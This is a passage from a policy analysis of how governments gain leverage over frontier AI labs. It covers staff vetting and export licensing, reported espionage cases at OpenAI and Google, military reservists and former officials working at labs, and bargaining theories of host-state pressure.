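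Israel publishes much less about its criteria. The General Security Service (Shin Bet) vets people for sensitive posts, and Malmab, a Defense Ministry directorate, oversees security at defence companies. Tamarack's Tel Aviv office could do ordinary commercial research without clearing its staff, but if it took on a classified defence project, officials would decide which employees could join.

Israel first vets many of its engineers as conscripts, before they have a civilian employer, so it has records on them that Britain and the United States usually lack for new graduates. This can put Arab citizens at a disadvantage, because most are exempt from military service and so have no such record.

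### A technology control plan for a lab

Most work at a frontier lab is unclassified, so the lab has to decide for itself who may see what. Defence companies and chipmakers have long used technology control plans for this. According to Just Security, the Commerce Department's guidance calls for management commitment, physical security, information security, personnel screening, training and self-evaluation.

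A lab would first sort jobs by the harm someone in them could do. The table follows Just Security's proposal, with examples from Tamarack.

| What the employee can do | Example | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Work without access to unreleased models or weights | Product engineer | Immigration status and government blacklists |
| Question unreleased models or test them for cyber and weapons risks | Evaluation researcher | Review of travel, contacts and foreign business ties |
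| Move raw weights or disable safeguards | A few infrastructure engineers | Detailed questionnaire, assessment of foreign influence and finances, continuing checks |

Logging has to work differently in AI labs than in other industries. An aircraft company can record who opened a file of controlled drawings, but a model can write controlled information that was never in a file, so a lab has to record employees' questions and the model's answers. These records can deter misuse and help the lab report an accidental release. They are also sensitive, because they may hold the most dangerous answers in one place.

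Just Security recommends screening staff by their contacts instead of their nationality. It takes the idea from a provision in the arms regulations that covers employees of foreign companies holding American technical data. Under that provision, nationality alone does not disqualify an employee, but the company must check for regular travel to certain countries, business ties there and continuing contact with those countries' agents or nationals.

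Vetting people on their foreign contacts is fairer than excluding everyone with a particular passport, but the difference is smaller in practice than it sounds. A Chinese researcher who phones her parents every week has continuing contact with Chinese nationals, and so does an American married to someone from Shanghai. If reviewers treat every such contact as a warning, they will exclude most recent Chinese immigrants and some citizens as well. The test works better if reviewers also ask whether a contact has links to the state, has asked about the researcher's work or gives the researcher money.

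### Moving a Chinese researcher to model testing

Suppose that Tamarack's Chinese researcher, who is on a temporary visa, moves from product work to testing an unreleased model. Under a plan like the one above, the transfer would go roughly as follows:

1. Her manager lists what she will be able to reach. She will question the model through an internal website, with some safeguards off, but will not be able to copy the weights.
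2. Security staff review her travel, contacts and finances. For her product job they had checked only her immigration status and the blacklists.
3. Export lawyers sort the tests. General coding and reasoning questions are unlikely to produce controlled information. Some questions about malicious software or biological agents could produce technology on the Commerce list, and questions about missiles could produce arms data.
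4. She starts on the general tests at once. Tamarack applies for a Commerce licence for the second group and keeps her away from those tests while it waits. It excludes her from the missile tests, because the State Department would almost certainly refuse a licence.
5. The company logs her sessions. If a general test unexpectedly produces controlled information, reviewers isolate the answer and decide whether to report it.

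The Commerce licence would cover only her. Tamarack would have to describe the technology and send her CV, which officials would use to assess the risk that she might pass the information on. Officials are supposed to resolve an application or refer it to the president within 90 days, but they can pause that period while they wait for more information. They can also make approval conditional on the safeguards in the technology control plan.

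Her visa adds a second check, because a substantial change in duties can require a new H-1B petition, in which the employer must certify whether it needs an export licence to share technology with her. Even if a green card removed the need for a licence, Tamarack could still deny her access to raw weights if she had not passed its own vetting.

Sorting the tests in advance is the weakest step. Evaluators try unusual questions because they do not know what a new model will produce. A cautious lab could respond by excluding Chinese researchers from all safety testing. That would go well beyond the licence requirements, and the testing would lose some of the people best able to find faults.

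### Employment law and help from the government

Labs must also follow employment law, and many are headquartered in California. The state's Investigative Consumer Reporting Agencies Act applies when an employer pays an outside firm for a report on a person's character or way of life. The employer must disclose the inquiry, get written permission and let the person request a copy. In Senate testimony cited by Just Security, Tom Lyons of the 2430 Group, which works against economic espionage, said these rules can stop companies from checking for foreign influence, because companies should not share a counterintelligence assessment with its subject.

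There is a good argument for letting applicants see their vetting reports. They cannot correct mistakes in a report they haven't seen, and investigators can easily confuse people with common names, particularly when transliterating Chinese names into English. The law still allows vetting, and a lab that has its own staff do it may avoid some of the rules for outside reports.

Federal law also forbids employers to discriminate by national origin, with an exception for jobs that require a clearance. A separate rule protects citizens, refugees, asylees and most people who recently became permanent residents from discrimination based on citizenship status. In 2023 General Motors agreed to pay $365,000 after the Justice Department accused it of citing export compliance to demand unnecessary documents from permanent residents. A lab that rejected every Chinese-born applicant could break the law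 even if it said it was complying with export controls.

NSPM-11, the national-security memorandum that the White House issued in June 2026, lists "assisting with personnel vetting" among the ways agencies may help willing companies. Just Security suggests that the government could keep the sensitive information and give the lab only a recommendation about access. The lab would then not have to hold a secret file, and the government's vetting could reveal links that no private investigator would find.

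It would also give officials influence over staffing far beyond classified work. The memorandum sets no standard for these checks and gives employees no way to challenge mistakes. A lab could in theory ignore an unfavourable recommendation, but its managers would look negligent if the employee later stole something, so an agency might never need to order a lab to remove anyone.

### How officials have used the staffing question

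In a court declaration of 17 March 2026, Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who negotiated with Anthropic, argued that the company employed many foreign nationals, including many from China, and that this increased the risk because they might comply with China's National Intelligence Law. According to press accounts, he accepted that other American labs might have similar staff but thought their security assurances and more responsible leaders reduced the risk.

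Three days later, Thiyagu Ramasamy, who runs Anthropic's public-sector business, responded in a declaration that Anthropic employees had passed government clearance checks and that, to his knowledge, Anthropic was the only American AI company whose cleared staff had built models for classified networks. This answers the concern about the team that handles government models, but it answers less fully the concern about uncleared researchers who help train the models that the classified versions are based on.

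The larger weakness in Michael's argument is that it does not explain why the Pentagon singled out Anthropic. The Pentagon's own security agency had given the company a top-secret facility clearance. Michael's memo justifying the supply-chain-risk designation, as described in the August ruling of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, did not list foreign staff among its reasons. The judge concluded that "trust" was the only factor unique to Anthropic on which the government still relied. Michael may have been sincerely worried, but the workforce argument looks as if it was added to a decision already made on other grounds.

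According to Just Security, The Information reported that administration officials also floated a broader rule barring foreign employees at American labs from frontier models. Industry objections reportedly kept it out of the June executive order on AI. The report relies on unnamed sources, so it is unclear how seriously officials took the idea. Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department's letter to Anthropic briefly had the same effect as the proposed rule for two models.

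Rahman reports that in October 2026 Anthropic warned prospective investors that its public positions on AI policy could lead to "targeted immigration or visa actions affecting our personnel", as well as licensing restrictions, investigations and selective enforcement. The warning appeared in the part of a securities filing where companies describe what might go wrong, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so it is not evidence that officials have targeted anyone's visa.

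Rahman reports that the government has suspended Microsoft, Adobe and several other technology companies from PERM, the labour certification that many workers need for an employer-sponsored green card. If officials did the same to Tamarack, its Chinese researcher could remain subject to the deemed-export rule for years longer. The administration has also proposed ending the 60-day grace period in which foreign workers who lose their jobs can stay in the country. Without it, she would have less time to find another employer if she lost her job, and so more reason to avoid a dispute with Tamarack or the government.

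### The recording device at OpenAI

In October 2026, news reports described a suspected Saudi spy at OpenAI. The original public source is a criminal complaint in the federal court in San Francisco, which the Department of Justice summarised in *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026). The complaint charges Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi citizen who had been an engineer at OpenAI since July 2025, with using or trying to use a device to intercept conversations.

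According to the complaint, OpenAI staff found an audio recorder on 30 September, wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room. Cameras had recorded Alfozan near the room on several dates, although he was not authorized to enter it. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Engineer Charged Over Alleged Hidden Recording Device* (2026) reports that security staff also allegedly found a similar device in a bag with Alfozan's wallet and identification.

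OpenAI confirmed the discovery and dismissed him. The company said it had "no indications" that he improperly accessed or took model weights, source code or customer data, and the complaint does not explain what he might have wanted to do with any recordings (Tucker, 2026, *FBI arrests OpenAI employee accused of placing recording device*).

Later filings and reports suggested that he worked for Saudi Arabia. Prosecutors cited his frequent contact with a member of the Saudi royal family, according to Al-Monitor's *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case* (2026). CBS News' *Ex-OpenAI engineer accused of planting bug in office* (2026) reports that they also alleged a Saudi military official bought the plane tickets his wife and infant son used to leave the country. In late October, the FBI was considering economic espionage charges, according to The Jerusalem Post's *FBI weighs espionage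 charges against OpenAI engineer over Saudi ties*.

On 24 November, Judge Alex Tse allowed Alfozan's release on a $1 million bond. Bot Mutiny's *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room* (2026) quotes a defence motion in which his lawyer wrote that prosecutors admitted finding "no new evidence" of trade-secret theft or work as a Saudi agent. Prosecutors replied that their investigation was not over. According to KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy* (2026), they then asked another judge to send him back to jail, and a hearing was due on 3 December.

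OpenAI found a hidden recorder, and prosecutors have evidence that they say connects Alfozan to it. No court has found him guilty, and the public evidence does not establish that he acted for Saudi Arabia or obtained any secrets. The complaint describes a recorder hidden in a meeting room, which a security plan based only on access to models would miss. A review of staff contacts that covered only China, Russia and other embargoed countries would not have covered contacts with Saudi officials.

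### What vetting can prevent, and what it costs

The theft case against Linwei Ding, a Google engineer, is much stronger. The Department of Justice's *Chinese National Residing In California Arrested For Theft* announced his indictment for allegedly stealing AI trade secrets while secretly working for two companies in China. In January 2026 a jury convicted him of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. The evidence showed that he copied files to a personal account over many months, and that a colleague scanned his badge so that he appeared to be in the office while he was in China. Monitoring file transfers and asking about outside jobs could have exposed him sooner, and the same checks would work on a citizen.

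A ban based on nationality would not stop a host country's own citizens from spying. One of the men charged with spying for Saudi Arabia at Twitter was an American. A ban would also exclude thousands of people because of what a few might do. Supporters can answer that China has unusual power over its citizens, especially those with family there, and that the theft of one set of weights could do more harm than losing many recruits. This is a reasonable argument for closer checks on the few people who can copy weights, but it does little to justify excluding a product engineer who cannot.

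Losing researchers can also harm security, because a researcher whom an American lab turns away may well take a job with a Chinese competitor. ITIF's *AI Is Powering the US Economy, but Who's Powering AI* (2025) argues that for every Chinese-born AI researcher the United States attracts, China has one fewer. That count can overstate China's loss, since researchers can return home with what they have learned and can help colleagues in both countries.

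So far, few foreign AI researchers seem to have left the United States. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that of 100 researchers of Chinese origin who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 still did in 2025. CSET's *Despite recent obstacles, majority of international AI PhDs want to work* reports that more than 80 percent of international AI PhD graduates stayed for at least five years. Both studies cover people who had already come to the United States, and mostly describe the years before officials restricted foreign staff's access to a frontier model, so they do not measure how many students now choose to go elsewhere.

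Suspicion can also harm people who stay. From 2018 to 2022, the Justice Department's China Initiative investigated many academics over links to China, and several prominent cases collapsed. Yu Xie and colleagues surveyed about 1,300 Chinese-origin scientists at American universities and reported in 2023 that 72 percent did not feel safe as academic researchers. A researcher who expects her family ties to count against her has a reason to hide them, which would make it harder for a lab to learn that a foreign official had approached her.

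## Careers that cross between military or intelligence service and AI labs

Vetting is mostly meant to find ties to foreign governments, but labs also employ people who have served in their own country's armed forces or intelligence agencies, and a few who still serve. Many of these careers are public because companies announce senior appointments and staff post their CVs online. Any work they did for a former employer after changing jobs is much harder to discover.

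### How a past or present post could matter

Former intelligence officers usually owe their old service a lifelong duty of secrecy. In Britain, the Official Secrets Act 1989 makes it a crime for a former officer of GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency, to disclose anything about intelligence work without permission. This limits what the officer can tell a lab, but it does not oblige anyone to report the lab's secrets to the state. Reserve duty gives a government much more leverage, because the government can recall a lab's current employee to military service.

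| Possible route | How it would work | Evidence that would show it |
|---|---|---|
| Continuing legal duty | The army calls up a lab employee, who uses the lab's know-how in uniform | Call-up orders and a record of the work |
| Trust | Officials share warnings or approve projects faster because they know the person | Comparison with similar requests from labs without such staff |
| Knowing what to ask for | A former official tells a lab what an agency needs, or an agency what a lab could supply | Requests and proposals from before and after the hire |
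| Hope of contracts | Managers avoid a dispute with an agency they want as a customer | Internal papers that link a decision to a bid |
| Informal contact | Former colleagues exchange information without a formal request | Messages, diaries or testimony |

A CV can show only that someone had the opportunity to influence a lab's decisions. Most evidence of whether they did is in company files or classified archives, so outsiders can seldom tell an adviser who changed a decision from one who just attended meetings.

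### Conscription, Unit 8200 and Talpiot

Israel drafts most Jewish citizens at 18, men for about 32 months and women for about 24. The army tests pupils before they enlist, so its technical units can choose recruits from much of each age group rather than rely on applicants. Unit 8200, the main signals intelligence unit, intercepts communications, breaks codes and runs cyber operations. Recruits to the leading technical units generally train for two to six months before starting work.

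The Talpiot programme, which began in 1979, is much smaller and takes longer. It picks a few dozen recruits a year for their scientific ability and leadership potential. They take a degree at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem while training as officers, then spend about six more years in the forces, often in military research. Graduates leave in their late twenties with experience running projects and contacts throughout the defence establishment.

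Many technical veterans go into business, where the pay is better. By one count, about a hundred veterans of Unit 81, which develops technology for military intelligence, have founded some fifty companies.

Israeli veterans who join AI labs can still owe the army reserve duty. Most with reserve posts can be called up until they are 40, and officers until 45, while their employers hold their jobs for them. In ordinary times the law limits a soldier to 54 days of reserve duty over three years. After the Hamas attack of October 2023, the government called up about 300,000 reservists under emergency orders, and some served for hundreds of days. *Embracing the Organized Mess*, a 2023 study of Israeli defence AI by Dolinko and Antebi, says reserve service helps people in industry keep their military know-how current. Reserve service also brings civilian knowledge into the army.

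The clearest documented example comes from a March 2025 report by the Guardian, +972 Magazine and Local Call that Unit 8200 was training a language model on intercepted Arabic conversations, with help from reservists who had worked on such models in industry. Ori Goshen, co-chief executive of the Israeli company AI21 Labs, confirmed that some of his employees had worked on the project during reserve duty. The state therefore gained skills that private employers had helped develop. The reporting does not show that anyone brought an employer's weights, code or confidential methods.

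An engineer's skills are hard to separate from an employer's secrets. Suppose that an engineer in the Tel Aviv office of Tamarack, an imaginary Californian lab, spends 60 days helping Unit 8200 to train a model. The engineer knows which methods Tamarack tried and abandoned, and will probably avoid them, so the unit could benefit from confidential research without anyone asking for it. American export law might not prevent this, because most training methods need no licence for Israel. Tamarack would have to rely on its confidentiality agreement, and would struggle to discover a breach inside a classified unit.

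### Safe Superintelligence and other labs in Israel

Safe Superintelligence (SSI), the company Ilya Sutskever co-founded after leaving OpenAI, does some of its core research in Israel. It has raised $7 billion and has offices in Palo Alto and Tel Aviv, according to Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026). In March 2025, Globes' *SSI Israel hires first senior researchers* named four members of the Tel Aviv team:

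- Yair Carmon, a computer scientist on unpaid leave from Tel Aviv University
- Yaron Brodsky, a former Google software developer
- Shahar Papini, who had worked for the blockchain company Starkware
- Nitzan Tor, a mathematics graduate who had worked for an algorithmic trading company

The newspaper listed degrees and previous employers but no military service. Nationality doesn't establish whether the researchers served or what they did, because some Israelis do not serve and many who do serve have jobs unrelated to technology. Sutskever moved to Canada as a teenager.

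Globes reported that SSI recruited in Tel Aviv by word of mouth among friends, who could have met at university or Google as easily as in the army. An industry executive told the newspaper that staff in Tel Aviv and California worked on a common project with no real separation. If that is still true, a reservist in Tel Aviv might know as much about SSI's research as a colleague in California. But there is no public evidence that the army has called up anyone from the office, or that the Israeli government has asked SSI for information.

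OpenAI and Anthropic have much less at stake in Israel because their presence there is mainly commercial. In July, i24NEWS's *OpenAI expands to Israel* (2026) reported that OpenAI was hiring for sales, not research. In October, Globes' *AI giants establish Israeli presence* (2026) named two executives OpenAI had hired to promote its products, Motti Hadas and Ido Perlson, and three Israeli firms that partner with Anthropic. The article gave the executives' commercial experience but, again, no military records. Both labs hope to sell to the defence establishment, among other customers, which could give the Israeli government some leverage over them even if they employ no veterans.

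Other foreign companies also do research in Israel. The Israel Innovation Authority's *Strengthening the Global Leadership of Israeli High-Tech in the Age of AI* (2026) counts more than 400 multinational research and development centres, but that count covers the whole technology industry, so it is a poor guide to how many people there work on frontier models.

Lists of lab staff also leave out suppliers. An outside tester with access to an unreleased model may learn more about it than the lab's own sales staff. CTech's *Mapping the leading Israeli talent shaping the next era of AI*, by the venture investor Yonatan Mandelbaum, includes the founders of Irregular and Attestable, two companies that work with leading labs on security and safety, but it gives no service records for them either.

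### American reservists and former officials

In the United States, executives have joined the military by choice. In June 2025 the Army Reserve commissioned four of them as lieutenant colonels in a new unit, Detachment 201. They were Shyam Sankar of Palantir, Andrew Bosworth of Meta, Kevin Weil of OpenAI and Bob McGrew, a former OpenAI research chief who was advising Thinking Machines Lab. Each was expected to serve about 120 hours a year.

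Sampson (2026) reports in *US Army commissions second cohort of tech executives into innovation unit* that the unit is meant to connect the military with commercial technology. Three more executives joined in June 2026, one from Cloudflare, one from the investment firm Sutter Hill and one formerly of Reddit. Stan (2026) reports in *Big Tech execs join Army Reserve as conflict concerns grow* that ethics watchdogs have questioned the arrangement. Federal law generally bars officers from official work that would directly affect their employer's finances, but general advice to buy more commercial AI could still benefit companies like the executives' own.

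Weil's commission does not seem to have been necessary for OpenAI to win a Pentagon contract. OpenAI received an agreement worth up to $200 million within days of the commission, which looks suspicious, but Anthropic, Google and xAI received agreements of the same size a month later, and none of them had an executive among the first four officers. To find out whether the commission helped OpenAI in some other way, investigators would need to know what Weil worked on and whom he advised.

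The White House memorandum NSPM-11 also called for an "AI National Security Strategic Reserve" of experts from outside government, who would help federal agencies "as needed". It gave the Office of Personnel Management until early October 2026 to begin setting up the reserve. The memorandum does not specify whether members would have to answer a call-up, whether their employers could refuse to release them, or what they could reveal about their employers' research. If members are only consultants, the government will still have to persuade them to help, but a binding duty to serve would give it a new power to require work from lab employees who join.

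Former officials also hold senior positions at the labs. In 2024 OpenAI appointed Paul Nakasone, a retired general and former director of the National Security Agency, to its board, where he has a vote. In August 2025 it hired Aristedes Mahairas, who had spent nearly 24 years at the FBI, to run corporate security, according to *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026). Anthropic's national security advisory council, whose members only give advice, includes David Cohen, twice a deputy director of the CIA.

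Dan Driscoll's job is more closely tied to government customers. OpenAI hired him two months after he resigned as Secretary of the Army (Rogelberg, 2026, *OpenAI's hiring of former Army Secretary just 2 months after Pentagon resignation*). OpenAI announced on 2 November that he would advise on national security and help its teams understand what security institutions need. Gwanhoo Lee, a professor at American University, thought the move could raise conflict-of-interest concerns. Federal law restricts former senior officials from lobbying their old departments, but Driscoll can still explain to colleagues how the Army makes decisions. That mainly helps OpenAI understand the government better, though it could also lead the company to design products around military needs.

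Former officials joined Anthropic's council in 2025, but the company still refused the Pentagon's terms the next year, and the Pentagon designated it a supply-chain risk. This is evidence against the view that such appointments let Washington control a lab. The former officials may have had influence in matters that never became public, but they could not guarantee that the company and the Pentagon would agree.

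### China and Britain

In China, a link to the military may begin at university. The industry ministry oversees seven universities with extensive defence research, known abroad as the Seven Sons of National Defence. They include Beihang University and the Harbin Institute of Technology. The military directly runs the National University of Defense Technology. Since 2020 the United States has denied visas to some Chinese graduate students and researchers because of their links to institutions that support China's military.

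A degree from one of the seven universities is weak evidence that a particular researcher has a military connection, because these universities also teach large numbers of civilians. Employment in a defence laboratory or research written with military colleagues would be stronger evidence. Even then, an investigator would need to find a continuing duty or contact to show that the state could still use the connection.

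China's recruitment programmes try to attract experts from foreign companies and universities. Reuters reported in 2023 that one of them, Qiming, offered some recruits help with buying a home and signing bonuses of 3 million to 5 million yuan, then about $420,000 to $700,000. A recruit can accept such an offer without stealing anything, but it can also encourage people to promise more than they are entitled to bring. Linwei Ding, the Google engineer convicted of stealing AI secrets, had written in his application to a government-sponsored talent programme in Shanghai that he planned to help China reach the international level in computing infrastructure.

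In Britain, the best-documented moves are into the AI Security Institute. Its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, previously worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, came from OpenAI. Adam Beaumont, who became interim director in 2025, had been GCHQ's chief AI officer. The institute therefore has staff who know how labs work and staff who know what an intelligence agency might want from them. It would need much the same mix to test models well, so its staffing is weak evidence of whether GCHQ receives lab secrets. Direct moves from GCHQ to labs are hard to count, partly because the agency does not name most of its staff.

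### How much the state can demand

Compulsory service gives a government its strongest claim on people who move between military or intelligence service and AI labs. An Israeli reservist who ignores a call-up risks punishment, and the army does not have to offer the employer anything. This power is most useful against reservists who live in Israel, and the state can use it more easily to make them work than to get their employers' files.

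The Army has less power over the members of Detachment 201, who joined voluntarily and are valuable to it because of their civilian jobs. Pressing them too hard would discourage other executives from joining. The government normally has even less power over a former official hired by a lab, because the lab now pays the salary and can end the job. Former officials may still feel old loyalties, and those who hope to return to government have a reason to stay on good terms with officials, but neither obliges them to hand over information.

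Chinese recruitment programmes also rely on rewards, at least while recruits are abroad. Once recruits move to China, the government gains other leverage over them, including the reported travel limits on AI staff.

### Protection from spies as an alternative explanation

Labs may hire former intelligence officers simply because foreign spies are trying to steal from them. The workforce data company Revelio Labs counted nine counterintelligence hires at Anthropic in 2024, 14 in 2025 and 33 in 2026 up to mid-November. *The hottest job in AI right now may be counterintelligence* (Ma, 2026) reports these figures, which Reuters compiled, and gives OpenAI nine hires in 2025 and 22 in 2026. The counts are based on the jobs people were hired to do, so some of these hires may never have worked for a government. Anthropic was also growing quickly, which would have increased its security hiring even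 if the threat had stayed the same.

The job descriptions support the protective explanation. Huxiu's *年薪百万，硅谷大厂急招反内鬼专家* (2026) describes an OpenAI advertisement for an investigator who would search for insider threats and check suppliers. OpenAI asked for eight years' experience and offered a salary of $230,400 to $500,000. In early 2024, it had asked for only three years' experience for a similar but more junior post. Constantin reports that Anthropic has recruited from the intelligence agencies for "internal risk" jobs. Anthropic also warns in its securities filing that people have applied for jobs under false identities.

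Intelligence agencies are among the few employers that train people for this work. Christopher Falkenberg, a former Secret Service agent who runs a security firm, told Reuters that demand for experienced people exceeded supply. He has a commercial interest in saying so, but the salaries suggest he is right.

OpenAI also wanted its investigator to have a US security clearance, though reading a company's own logs doesn't require one. A clearance could help the investigator receive classified warnings about foreign spies. It would also give officials some influence over the job, because they can withdraw it.

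Recent scandals cannot explain most of the growth in hiring, which began long before OpenAI staff found the hidden recorder at the end of September 2026 and Nvidia's spy scandal broke in November. Ding's arrest in March 2024 fits the timing better, though labs had worried about theft before then.

Intelligence Online's *Ruée du secteur de l'IA vers les anciens du renseignement* (2026) suggests a commercial motive for such hiring: defence and intelligence contracts could sustain AI companies if their valuations fall. This could explain why a lab would hire someone like Driscoll, but it is a less convincing reason to hire an investigator who examines access records.

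Hiring someone to protect a lab can still bring the lab closer to the state. A former FBI agent who suspects an employee of spying will probably call the FBI, which may then learn about the lab's staff and research. Security teams may also investigate leaks. Huxiu lists OpenAI's dismissal of three researchers after a leak investigation among the reasons for the hiring, although the researchers dispute the company's account. It also says that security teams cannot veto executives' decisions, which limits what a former intelligence officer on such a team could impose on a lab.

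Influence would explain this hiring better than protection does if the people hired regularly took part in contract negotiations, or if labs that employed more of them gave agencies more access than comparable labs did. No public evidence establishes either pattern. For now, the need for scarce security skills adequately explains most of the counterintelligence hiring.

### Whether anyone has passed lab information to a state

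No former military or intelligence officer is publicly documented to have passed a frontier lab's secrets to a government. The closest American prosecutions are those of Ding and Abdulrahman Alfozan, the Saudi engineer accused of bugging OpenAI, and neither man is publicly known to have been such an officer. Ding's economic espionage conviction required proof that he knew or intended that the theft would benefit a foreign government, but not that an official received the files.

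*Saudi man suspected of spying on OpenAI released on bond* (Combs, 2026) reports that Alfozan's LinkedIn profile listed a job at Meta before OpenAI. Prosecutors allege that a member of the Saudi royal family repeatedly tried to recruit him for an AI project in Saudi Arabia, and that he replied that he would not leave OpenAI until his shares vested (ABC News, *OpenAI employee arrested for listening device communicated with Saudi royal, feds say*, 2026). A Saudi engineer could discuss such a job for ordinary reasons. The alleged recorder is much more incriminating, particularly because OpenAI also briefed government officials in the room. But the Department of Justice reported that the device's contents were encrypted, and the judge who granted bail cited insufficient evidence that Alfozan was spying for the Saudi government (The Jerusalem Post, *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged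 spying case*).

The AI21 reservists are better evidence that a state can benefit when people move between industry and the military, because they are known to have worked on an intelligence model. But the public evidence shows only that they contributed their skills, not that they shared their employer's secrets.

Prosecutions are also a poor way to find cases of people helping their own government. If a former National Security Agency officer told old colleagues about a lab's unreleased model, the lab might have a claim for breach of confidence, but American prosecutors would have little reason to bring charges. The lab might never learn of the conversation, and if it did, it might not want to sue someone with friends at an agency it wanted as a customer.

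## Arguments about when host-state pressure works and when it backfires

A state's hold over a lab depends partly on whether the lab, its staff and its customers can go elsewhere. Scholars have studied this question since the 1970s, when many developing countries nationalised foreign-owned mines and oilfields. Their theories apply fairly well to data centres and hosted models, but less well to model weights, which anyone with access can copy, and to researchers, who can resign and move.

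### Vernon's obsolescing bargain

The economist Raymond Vernon set out the older theory in *Sovereignty at Bay* (1971). A mining company that can choose among several countries can demand low taxes, because governments compete for the mine. The company cannot move the mine once it is dug, so the government can then raise taxes or seize it. Vernon called this an obsolescing bargain. *From the Obsolescing Bargain to the Political Bargaining Model* (Eden, Lenway and Schuler, 2004) adds that bargaining power shifts to the government faster when officials see large profits leaving the country and local firms learn enough to take over.

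In *Testing the bargaining hypothesis in the manufacturing sector in developing countries* (1987), Stephen Kobrin studied 563 subsidiaries of American manufacturers in 49 countries. He found that bargaining power shaped the outcomes, but that manufacturers did not necessarily lose it over time, as mining and oil companies did. A manufacturer can keep supplying new technology, which the host would lose by seizing the plant. In Mexico's car industry, as Eden and colleagues recount, the government had the most bargaining power when foreign carmakers wanted to enter the market, and less once local suppliers depended on those carmakers.

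A Gulf data centre is fixed in place like a mine, but its need for a continuing supply of new chips and models makes it more like a factory. Model weights fit the theory badly because a lab whose model is copied still has the original, whereas a company whose mine is seized loses it. The lab can also move its own copy out of the country quickly, since a model with one trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes about four and a half hours to send over a one-gigabit-per-second connection.

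Researchers also give a state little leverage unless it can stop them from leaving the country. China could do that to the founders of Manus. Theirs is the known AI case closest to Vernon's account, although the company had already moved its business to Singapore.

Vernon was writing about foreign companies in poorer countries, whereas Anthropic's dispute was with its home government. A lab usually has more to lose at home, where it has its headquarters, most of its staff and often its planned share listing. But allies can help a company under pressure from either a home or a foreign government. When Chile nationalised its copper mines in 1971, the American company Kennecott, which had built alliances in Chile and abroad, got nearly full compensation, while Anaconda, which had no Chilean allies, got none. Security researchers and foreign governments supported Anthropic in June 2026, but it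 also made concessions, so it is hard to tell how much their support helped.

### Weaponized interdependence

*Weaponised interdependence*, by the political scientists Farrell and Newman (2019), looks at networks rather than single investments. Companies tend to join the network that others already use, so traffic converges on a few hubs. SWIFT, the messaging service through which banks arrange international payments, grew from about 500 firms in 1977 to some 11,000 institutions in 2016. A state with power over a hub can watch what passes through it, which Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect, and can cut others off from it, which they call the chokepoint effect.

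To apply pressure, a host state needs suitable laws and agencies as well as a hub on its territory. In 2019, Farrell and Newman judged that the United States and its allies could use SWIFT both to monitor others and to exclude them. They judged that the United States could use the internet only for monitoring, because no domestic institution could make American internet companies cut other countries off. The June order suggests that export law can fill this gap for hosted models, at least until a court rules otherwise. In *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance* (2026), Froman, president of the American think tank the Council on Foreign Relations, compares the American position to China's control of magnets and Iran's hold on the Strait of Hormuz.

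Anthropic's June promises to report misuse also create a mild panopticon effect, because they give the government a partial view of what foreigners do on the company's servers.

Both effects depend on traffic continuing to pass through the hub. This holds for a hosted model but not for a downloaded one, which runs without contacting its developer. Farrell and Newman cite oil as a market that no state can easily control because it has too many suppliers. The market for AI models becomes more like it as good open-weight models multiply. Researchers do not pass through a hub either, although those who need enormous computers have few possible employers.

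Advanced chips look more like a lasting chokepoint, but Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that they are a temporary one, because smugglers evade export controls and developers find ways to train good models with less computing power. It accepts that the controls have limited Chinese companies' computing resources.

Farrell and Newman also expected targets to respond. When Washington cut the Chinese telecoms company ZTE off from its suppliers, Beijing began to reconsider its reliance on foreign chips. Farrell and Newman thought that losing allies would do more damage to American power, because allies are best able to build alternative hubs.

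### A small model of compliance

This model is only an illustration, with invented numbers. Suppose that Tamarack, the imaginary lab, has its main research office in a country whose government makes a demand. Complying would cost Tamarack C. If it refuses and stays, it faces a penalty L with probability p, so the expected penalty is pL. Moving away would cost E. Tamarack complies when C is lower than both pL and E. Otherwise, it refuses and stays if pL is lower than E, and moves away if E is lower.

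| Situation | C | pL | E | What Tamarack does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point: p = 0.5, L = 10 | 2 | 5 | 8 | Complies |
| Moving is easy | 2 | 5 | 1 | Leaves |
| Moving was easy, but the state bars key staff from leaving | 2 | 5 | 7 | Complies |
| The threat is hard to believe: p = 0.1 | 2 | 1 | 8 | Refuses and stays |
| The penalty has lost force: L = 3 | 2 | 1.5 | 8 | Refuses and stays |

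An exit ban raises E because the company would have to leave some of its most valuable people behind. A claim based on origin also raises E, because the state may still punish the company after it leaves. If the probability of punishment is q, an easy move costs 1 + 10q instead of 1. Once q is above 10 percent, moving costs more than complying. Beijing had leverage over Manus's founders, investors and buyer, so q was high. It would be much lower for a company whose founders, money and customers were all outside China.

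The model is too simple in several respects. Giving in once may invite further demands, so C can be higher than the first demand alone would suggest. Researchers also decide for themselves whether to stay or leave, and some may resign from a lab that complies. Nobody can observe C directly, either. Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms at great expense, perhaps because it cared deeply about its limits on military use, or perhaps because it doubted that Hegseth would carry out the threat. Both explanations fit the model, so it cannot be used to tell which is right.

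The last row matters most for the debate over the June order. An export ban hurts a lab by cutting it off from foreign customers. If a government uses such bans so often that those customers leave, the next ban will hurt less, and the lab will have less reason to give in.

### The backfire argument and its evidence

Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) make the fullest case that this is already happening, in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*. They argue that after seeing access disappear overnight, foreign companies and governments will look for suppliers that Washington cannot cut off. The easiest alternatives to find are open-weight models, many of them Chinese.

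They point to three releases:

- On 13 June, the day after the order, the Chinese lab Z.ai released GLM-5.2 under a permissive licence and advertised it as available across borders.
- A day later, the city government of Rio de Janeiro published an open model that builds on Qwen, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba.
- The Japanese lab Sakana promoted its Fugu Ultra model as offering "frontier capability without the risk of export controls".

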